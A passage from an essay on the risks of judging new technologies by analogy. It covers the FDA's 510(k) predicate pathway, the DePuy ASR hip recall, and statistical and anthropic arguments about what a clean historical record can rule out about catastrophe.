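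A new device is substantially equivalent if it passes both parts of a test:

1. It has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It has the same technological characteristics as the predicate, or it has different ones but is at least as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

The first part of the test is whether the two devices fill the same role. The second is, roughly, what the new device can do that the predicate could not. The law therefore doesn't rely on role alone, and an FDA reviewer who applied the second part strictly would catch many of the problems described so far. But the pathway uses an analogy to excuse a device from a clinical trial. This use of analogy most needs a covering fact of the kind Norton demands, and the law doesn't require one. The pathway also compares the new device with a predicate rather than with a fixed standard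 of safety, so clearance means only that the device seems no worse than one whose own safety may never have been tested.

O'Reilly, who helped negotiate the final text of the law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that the negotiators intended substantial equivalence as a temporary bridge between the devices of 1976 and newer ones, and that they didn't want to copy the cost and complexity of drug approval.

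### How chains of predicates form

Once the FDA has cleared a device, another manufacturer can cite it as a predicate, so a device cleared today may depend on a long chain of predicates going back to before 1976. Each comparison in the chain may be reasonable even if the first and last devices have little in common. Suppose, for example, that reviewers never object to an artificial hip whose ball is 10% wider than its predicate's. If each new ball is that much wider, a chain that starts at 28 millimetres will pass 60 millimetres after eight clearances (28 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 60.02), although no reviewer compared the last ball with the first.

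Manufacturers can also cite several predicates at once, taking the shape from one and the material from another, a practice critics call a *split predicate*. Even though every feature has a precedent, the combination may be new, and the separate predicates can't show how the features will behave together.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, and the FDA's database had no summary for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results and no clinical data. If one of these eleven meshes has an undiscovered fault, its descendants may share it, making the ancestor a possible source of common-cause failure.

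### The DePuy ASR hip

In an artificial hip, a ball on a stem in the thigh bone turns inside a cup in the pelvis. The cup usually has a plastic lining, which sheds particles that can damage the surrounding bone as it wears. Several manufacturers tried to avoid this by making both the ball and the inside of the cup from metal. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in 2003 as a cap for the patient's own bone, and adapted it for full hip replacements as the ASR XL.

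Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 different cups. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) adds that the ancestry went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients who received them were much more likely to need a second operation. The ASR XL was also a split predicate, since its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each had a precedent, but no earlier device had combined them.

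Ardaugh and his colleagues date the clearance to July 2008. DePuy's summary of its application, which Innolitics reproduces, shows that this clearance only added larger sizes to a system that the FDA had already cleared. DePuy cited seven predicates, including its earlier ASR cups, and stated that the larger version "does not raise any new issues of safety or effectiveness". The FDA agreed after 86 days, without a clinical study. By then, according to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, Australia's joint registry had reported high rates of *revision* (surgery to repair or replace an implant) for the ASR in 2007. The reviewers could have seen a warning in the comparison with the earlier ASR if the law had required them to ask how patients with it were doing.

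The ASR failed partly because its cup was shallow, which let the ball press on the rim. The film of fluid between the two surfaces tends to break down there, and the metal then wore quickly. The junction between the ball and the stem also shed debris. The BMJ reported that a reaction to this debris destroyed the soft tissue around the joint, leaving some patients with long-term disability. Cobalt and chromium also entered the blood. A surgeon who knew only hips with a plastic lining would not have expected the bearing to shed metal, because theirs can't do so in this way.

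In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. bpacnz's *Testing serum cobalt* gives a failure rate of 49% at six years, which is so much higher that it probably describes a different group of patients. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian five-year revision rates of 10.9% for the resurfacing version of the ASR and 4% for other resurfacing hips. Those other hips served the same purpose and generally had the same kind of bearing, so metal surfaces alone don't explain the ASR's high revision rate.

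DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. The FDA's record of the recall, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011), lists device design as the cause. Hospitals could return unused hips, but patients who had the implant were to have check-ups at least once a year for five years. Doctors were to consider blood tests and scans for patients who had symptoms or a cup angled at more than 45 degrees, and another operation if the tissue showed damage.

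Ardaugh and his colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since it was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. That depends on the trial's length and size. If DePuy had given 300 patients the ASR XL and 300 an ordinary hip, the English and Welsh rates imply about 39 revisions in the first group and 9 in the second over five years, a clear difference. But trials of high-risk devices typically follow patients for only six to nine months. At a steady rate, there would be about six revisions against one after nine months, which could be chance. The early gap would probably have been even smaller, because the ASR's failures became more frequent with time. The registry revealed the difference sooner because it covered far more patients.

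### The share of recalls and the rate of recalls

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) produced the first widely quoted figure about the pathway in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*. They checked how each device on the FDA's list of high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance, and another eight involved devices exempt from review. *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, from the National Center for Health Research, quotes an FDA spokeswoman's reply that the 80 recalls "should be kept in perspective".

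She had a point, because 71% is the share of recalls that came from the pathway, and someone choosing a device needs to know how likely a cleared device is to be recalled. A pathway that handles nearly all devices will account for most recalls even if it works well. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, therefore started from every device that reached the market through either route between 2008 and 2017, and checked which ones had been recalled by the end of 2019. In a Class I recall, the most serious kind, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. (The FDA numbers recalls the opposite way from devices.)

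| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Recall rate | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 | 16 |
| Share of all devices with a Class I recall | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Class I recall rate | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The 510(k) pathway supplied 98.9% of the devices studied (28,246 out of 28,556) and a slightly smaller share of those recalled. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall that 510(k) devices had, and 7.3 times the hazard of a Class I recall.

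A higher recall rate among devices with premarket approval doesn't show that comparison with a predicate protects patients better than a trial does. Devices go through premarket approval because they are dangerous if they fail, and regulators watch them more closely afterwards. The FDA also records a recall against the original approval even if a later modification caused the fault, which makes the rate for approved devices look higher. Nobody has run a fair test, which would send similar devices through both routes.

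Recalls are also a poor measure of whether the comparison was sound. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, found that 98.4% of devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 were free of recalls after one year, and 91.5% after six. He attributed 28.8% of recalls to manufacturing errors, which can happen even when the comparison is sound, and 28.4% to design. If those proportions apply to the 8.5% of devices with a recall within six years, between 2 and 3% of cleared devices were recalled because of their design. Some recalls address a fault that affects fewer than 1% of units. On the other hand, counts of Class I recalls leave out the ASR XL, one of the worst failures in the pathway's history, because the FDA put its recall in Class II, the category for harm that is reversible or unlikely to be serious.

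### What a predicate's own record predicts

A manufacturer may cite a predicate that has had a Class I recall, unless the FDA or a court has ordered it off the market. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. They also found that devices descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with devices descended from matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

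The study was observational, so some of the excess may come from types of device that are prone to problems whatever their predicates. Even so, the result suggests that comparing a device with its predicate gives useful information about risk, probably because the new device often keeps the design that caused the predicate's problems. The law lets the manufacturer use the comparison as a reason to clear the new device, but doesn't require anyone to count the predicate's bad record against the new device.

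A second study in the same issue of *JAMA*, by Everhart and colleagues, examined devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that devices whose applications cited several predicates were more likely to be recalled, as one would expect if the objection to split predicates is right. Maisel had noticed a similar pattern, but he pointed out that applications with many predicates often cover many products, which creates more chances of a recall.

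Gradual change seems to be a problem for approved devices too. Manufacturers can modify them through supplements to the original approval, often with little or no new clinical evidence. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. A device that was tested in a trial can gradually become different from the version patients in the trial received, much as cleared devices become different from their predecessors.

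### Devices that use artificial intelligence

Most medical devices with an AI component, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, have reached the American market through the same pathway. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 of them against the FDA's recall database and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. The share free of recalls was 96.6% after one year and 91.8% after five. Maisel's figures for all cleared devices from an earlier period were 98.4% and 92.6%. By this rough comparison, AI devices were about twice as likely as cleared devices in general to be recalled in their first year, but only slightly more likely over five years.

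Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were associated with a lack of reported clinical validation, with an odds ratio of 2.8. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar association among 903 devices, but the evidence for an effect was much weaker once they accounted for other characteristics. Before that adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, against 2.6% of those with one. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Of products combining software with a device, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

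Among the recalled devices in their study, the most common problem was that people didn't use the product as the manufacturer expected. Comparing intended uses is poorly suited to catching this, because the manufacturer defines the intended use. Two programs may have the same stated purpose of helping a radiologist check a scan, but one may be so convincing that the radiologist stops checking.

### Whether to keep the pathway

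In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, finished a review of the 510(k) pathway and recommended phasing it out. The main argument for doing so is that substantial equivalence was never a test of safety. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ASR's ancestry, said that high-risk devices should go through randomised trials in people, and that even premarket approval doesn't always require them.

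Defenders of the pathway can reply that most cleared devices are never recalled and that very few have a serious recall. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices, or 0.3%. Requiring trials for every device would delay useful products and probably stop some small companies from making them. In Dubin's ten-year sample, the FDA each year cleared about 2,825 devices by comparison and approved 31 by the stricter route, so using the stricter route for all of them would give it about ninety times as many full applications to review. Even Everhart's co-author Pinar Karaca-Mandic, whose study found problems with the choice of predicates, says that the pathway "energizes innovation and competition" and wants more guidance rather than abolition.

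Trials also catch fewer problems than their supporters might hope. In *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, Craven (2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had been subject to a serious recall and 10.4% to a Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Few features of the devices or their trials predicted which devices would be recalled, and the researchers concluded that regulators need better surveillance after approval.

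The defence is persuasive for a new size of bandage or a slightly altered scalpel, where a fault will probably show up soon and doctors can use something else. It is much weaker for permanent implants, which are hard to remove and whose faults may take years to appear. Congress made roughly this distinction in 1976 when it put the riskiest devices in Class III, and many of the pathway's worst problems come from Class III devices that were cleared through it anyway. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 13 of Zuckerman's 80 cleared devices with high-risk recalls were in Class III. The ASR was also a Class III device.

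### What the FDA has changed

Congress told the FDA in 1990 to schedule the end of this exception for Class III devices. At the end of 2012, 19 types of Class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use the 510(k) pathway. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes the FDA's May 2011 order that makers of these hips study patients who already had them. The FDA eventually gave manufacturers until 18 May 2016, almost six years after DePuy's recall, to apply for premarket approval if they wanted to keep selling hips of the ASR's type.

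The rule on recalled predicates has changed less. In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, which advises manufacturers to choose predicates that have had no design-related recalls. The guidance would not be binding even if finalized, and the FDA told manufacturers that it did not intend to change the legal standard. A later FDA plan lists the guidance as "under construction". Joseph Ross, a Yale professor and one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that only Congress can close the loophole.

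### When a recall comes too late

The FDA can accept the risk of clearing devices by comparison because it expects to correct some of its decisions later. A Class I recall for 0.8% of devices may be acceptable in exchange for getting thousands of useful products to patients quickly, provided that somebody notices each fault while it has harmed relatively few people, the manufacturer can take the product back or repair it, and doctors can treat those it has hurt. Everyone else is then safer because regulators and manufacturers know what to look for next time.

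Some technologies are harder to fix or withdraw after release than others. A software company can often repair a faulty program remotely. DePuy could collect unused hip implants from hospitals, but each patient with a failing implant needed surgery, and some never recovered fully. Governments could stop the production of CFCs but could not retrieve the gas already in the air, and the ozone layer will take decades to recover.

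A *catastrophic outcome* is one so large or irreversible that people can't correct it by learning from the first occurrence. It could be over before anyone identified the fault, continue to do harm after people stopped using the technology, or leave too few people and institutions to apply the lesson. The FDA's record therefore supports comparison by role only for harms that the agency can detect and limit after a device is on sale. An assessor who proposes to rely on the comparison for a technology that might cause a catastrophe has to say who would notice the first failure, how they would stop the next one, and whether they would still be able to do so after the first.

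## What a clean record of earlier technologies says about catastrophe

If people can't correct a catastrophe after it happens, they need a way to rule it out beforehand. They usually point out that no refrigerant, sedative or other invention has ever ended a civilisation. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* attributes a general version of this argument to *Pessimists Archive*, a podcast about people's past fears of the telephone, the bicycle and the novel. Its producers ask, "Why can't we trust our own history?" The article argues in reply that past successes are irrelevant when a technology brings new problems.

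That reply goes too far, because a clean record is still evidence. The fourth step in judging a new technology is to work out how large a harm we can rule out from the record, and how confidently.

### What a run of harmless cases can rule out

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* says that if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is:

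(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows from treating every possible rate, from never to always, as equally likely before the first trial. If the event has never happened, s is 0 and the chance is 1/(n + 2).

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of a best guess. If each trial has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than 3/n, n harmless trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

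| Trials without harm | Chance of harm in the next trial (Laplace) | 95% upper limit (rule of three) | Chance of at least one harm in as many trials again (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 102, or 0.98% | 3% | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002, or 0.10% | 0.3% | 50.0% |

Doctors use the rule of three to avoid reading too much into a record with no bad outcomes. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when someone reports a complication rate of zero. In a hypothetical example from *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed*, a hospital moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no harm among the first 100, but the risk could still be as high as 3%. Drug regulators also apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings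 of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The last column of the table matters most for catastrophe. By Laplace's reasoning, after n trials without harm, the chance of at least one harm in the next n trials is n/(2n + 1), which is just under a half for any long record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Counting each of those 81 years as a trial gives a chance of 1 in 83 for the next year, an upper limit of 3.7% a year, and roughly even odds over the next 81 years. This is a poor forecast because it ignores everything else we know about nuclear weapons, but it shows how little the number of years without nuclear use can establish about the risk.

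Counting also can't show that the probability of a catastrophe is as small as people want it to be. To bring the upper limit on that probability down to one in a million, an assessor would need three million harmless trials, and no role has been filled by that many different technologies.

A reasonable and common alternative to Laplace's starting assumption gives 0.5/(n + 1), which roughly halves the estimates in the table. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such supposedly neutral assumptions can give conflicting estimates when the event hasn't happened yet, and recommends using whatever else one knows. It says that "it is better to be candid than conservative", partly because a cautious upper limit can mislead when used in later calculations.

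### Whether the next case comes from the same process

Both formulas assume that the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. The third step, looking for what the new technology can do that earlier ones in the same role couldn't, is partly a check on this assumption.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) retells a story about Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, and nuclear fission is a different process.

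Suppose an analyst in 1945 had listed 1,000 earlier kinds of bomb and shell, none of which had left a place radioactive. Laplace's rule would have given a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next one would. But the physicists at Los Alamos knew that an atomic bomb would produce intensely radioactive material, and the record of chemical explosives had no bearing on that. The record was still useful for risks that the new bomb hadn't changed. Bombers carrying ordinary bombs had sometimes crashed, and bombers carrying nuclear ones crashed too, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968.

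Both rules also assume that the trials are independent. A thousand copies of one machine running through the same uneventful year may amount to little more than one trial if a shared fault could stop them all.

### Choosing which past cases to count

An assessor first has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which to take a frequency. Every technology belongs to many classes. In 1930, an assessor could have classed Freon as a refrigerant, and leaking refrigerants had hurt only people in the building. Freon was also a synthetic gas that does not break down in the lower atmosphere, a class with almost no members and therefore no record. A hostile critic might have grouped it with the other inventions of its developer, Thomas Midgley, who had already developed leaded petrol.

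The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but a narrower class usually contains fewer cases, so a clean record in it is weaker evidence of safety. If 1,000 household products have caused no harm of some kind, the upper limit on the rate of that harm is 0.3%. If the assessor keeps only the ten products most like the new one, the limit rises to about 26%.

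Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that giving up on frequencies doesn't avoid this difficulty. Someone who defines probability as a reasonable degree of belief still has to say what the belief should depend on. His solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Freon has one probability of doing harm given that it is a refrigerant, and another given that it never breaks down in the lower atmosphere. We shouldn't expect a single probability that depends on no description. For an assessor, this means stating the class along with the probability, and giving the probability for at least one other class.

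Despite this problem, past frequencies often beat detailed reasoning about the case at hand. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued this in 1993 with the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that perhaps 40% of similar teams had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He hadn't thought of this when he made his own estimate. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo called reasoning from the details of a project the *inside view*, and reasoning from the record of similar projects the *outside view*.

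The economist Robin Hanson has applied the outside view to much larger questions. In 2008 he used a handful of past jumps in the economy's growth rate to forecast another, possibly driven by intelligent machines. The curriculum expert had many similar cases to draw on and knew how most of them had turned out. Hanson had only a few, spread over the whole of history, so his forecast depends mostly on what he chose to count as a case.

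Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, objected in 2021 that people had begun to use "outside view" for almost anything other than detailed reasoning, including loose analogies, extrapolated trends and a general suspicion of strange conclusions. Research on forecasting supports starting from how often something has happened in a suitable class of cases, and he complained that sharing a label with this method gave the others undeserved credibility. He proposed that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

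Many role-based analogies deserve this criticism. "We've had new sedatives before, and they were fine" sounds like a claim about frequency. Anyone who makes it should be able to list the sedatives, explain why they chose those, and say how many people checked for the harm in question. Before thalidomide, hardly anyone had checked sedatives for harm to the fetus, so their clean record on that point mostly reflected a lack of data.

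### Records that only survivors can read

A further problem is that the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore understates how often such events happen.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period. Five hundred have the eruption. If intelligent life survives only one eruption in ten, 50 of those planets still have inhabitants afterwards, as do all 500 that escaped. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50 have an eruption in their past. Their historians will see a rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%, although the true rate is 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, survivors will find the event in their past with probability:

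PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The deadlier a type of event is, the more the historical record understates its probability. If such events leave no survivors (Q = 0), observers will find none in their past, however common the events are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already proposed a way to put an upper bound on the risk of cosmic disasters without relying on Earth's own survival.

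Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He points out that survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because a planet is more likely to survive for a long time if they are. In his analysis, this lowers the risk estimate by as much as the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe raises it, so people can use the observed frequency.

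Their own numbers can show how this works. Suppose history covers 11 periods, with one eruption that people survived, and compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a true rate of 1 in 11:

- Among planets that survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2.
- But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the rate is 1 in 11.
- Dividing 280 by 3.9 leaves odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

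Someone who ignored survival and only counted eruptions would get the same 72 to 1. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth and would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone here. The Martian can treat humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas sees no reason why people on Earth, who know the same facts, should conclude otherwise.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar objection with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Her survival is evidence that she has the safer gun, because players who keep their gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. According to the post, the original argument works only if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves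 solely with observers at the same stage of their planet's history, which seems an arbitrary restriction.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose a cold war had either a 99% or a 10% chance of leading to human extinction, and both seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of survival was 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so our survival makes the safer case 90 times as likely as the other. According to the post, the two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give this same result. The post also cites Michael Vassar's observation that most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If such wars were common, most people would therefore expect to find one in their past.

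Thomas and the other critics have the stronger argument, though philosophers still disagree about reasoning from one's own existence. But the historical record, taken at face value, is much more useful for judging the risk of natural disasters than the risk of technologies. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and many newer technologies have no useful record.

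### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. So far they have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and balls in various shades of grey. They haven't yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to care.

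He supports this with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that few governments have managed it. Physicists in the 1930s didn't know they would be so hard to make. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, cities would probably not have lasted long.

Inventors don't draw from the urn at random. If they did, we could apply Laplace's rule, and a thousand draws without a black ball would make the next draw fairly safe but leave an even chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand. Nielsen considers the argument that a simple way of destroying the world would already have been found by accident. He replies that accidents produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the physics can find the dangerous ones directly.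 Better understanding could therefore make future draws more dangerous than past ones.

A ball's colour can also change. Nielsen notes that whether a new germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond to it. A vaccine can therefore turn a black ball grey, so the order of inventions matters. Bostrom's definition allows for some of this, because a black ball is a technology that would devastate civilisation under present conditions, with limited policing, weak global governance and at least a few people willing to cause mass destruction. He suggests remedies including far more surveillance and stronger world government. Many critics find these alarming, and Bostrom acknowledges that they could help a tyrant.

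Nielsen proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom leaves open whether his own hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. That seems fair, since the urn analogy shows why a clean record proves little but gives no evidence that any such technology is possible.

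### When the reassuring argument is itself wrong

An assessor may have something better than a record, such as a calculation showing that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

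P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. The other rows below use invented numbers of the sort that might apply to a role-based analogy.

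| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

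The third row might describe a new kind of bandage. The comparison with older bandages could easily be wrong, but nobody can think of a way for a bandage to cause a catastrophe, so a mistake would hardly matter. The last row shows why few people need the formula for ordinary risks.

Most arguments have a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out or its arithmetic contains a mistake, and Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of each separately. Their example of an inadequate model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test,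 whose designers misjudged how its lithium would react.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, so people can pick a number that gives the alarming or reassuring answer they want. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this chance is for particle colliders, the case they care about most. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny risk estimate reflects too much confidence than for producing a replacement.

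They also answer the complaint that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that it is sound raises the risk to about one in ten million (0.1 × 10⁻⁶, plus a negligible amount). One of their examples of a mistake that experts had missed was a collider safety argument that failed to allow for survivorship, but if Thomas is right, that was not a mistake.

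A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But comparing a new refrigerant with ammonia and then with sulphur dioxide doesn't provide two independent arguments, because neither comparison covers hazards that refrigerant makers have never looked for.

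The formula also applies to warnings. Suppose somebody argues that a technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and a reader thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being sound. If the risk is 0.1% when the argument is unsound, the reader should put the chance of disaster at about 5% (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001). She then has good reason to look into the warning even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

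### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Famous failures such as Freon and thalidomide can make unexpected harm look more common than it is. A Quillette article tries to justify general suspicion of new technology by citing a 95% failure rate for new consumer products, but poor sales are not evidence of harm. Many feared technologies proved manageable. The best-documented example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

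In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the dangers better.

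About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and to go on deferring the most dangerous ones. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was still worried, and that summer it halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

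Government scientists then tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Officials began to relax the rules within three years. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by altered bacteria, which took over a role that insulin from pigs and cattle had filled for sixty years. Berg later wrote that millions of experiments had caused no documented hazard to public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

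We can't tell from the good outcome alone whether the danger was small or the precautions worked. The mouse experiments and the relaxation of the rules are better evidence, and both suggest the danger was smaller than people had feared, at least for ordinary laboratory work. By the rule of three, even a million harmless experiments would be compatible with up to three accidents in the next million, which would be too many if one could start a pandemic.

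The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda. During the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly trying to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. Decades of safe work by careful biologists are no evidence about the risk from such weapons.

The pause did relatively little harm, since it delayed some experiments by only a year or two and researchers were soon making useful drugs. Other false alarms have done more harm, including the one that led to the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

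### What a fair sample would need

To learn how often comparisons by role mislead people, researchers would have to start from a list of technologies that somebody had drawn up without regard to how they turned out, such as every new sedative or refrigerant between 1900 and 1980. For each one, they would need to find what people had predicted from earlier occupants before anyone knew the result. They would also have to wait long enough, given that the X-ray cancers took about twenty years to appear and CFCs were on sale for more than forty before anybody found the ozone hole. Each case would then fall into one of four groups:

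| | The comparison raised an alarm | The comparison reassured people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm followed | Remembered as a warning that people should have heeded | Remembered as a disaster, like thalidomide |
| No such harm followed | Sometimes remembered as a panic | Hardly anybody writes about these |

The bottom right group is probably much the largest, and without it nobody can calculate how often reassurance was justified.

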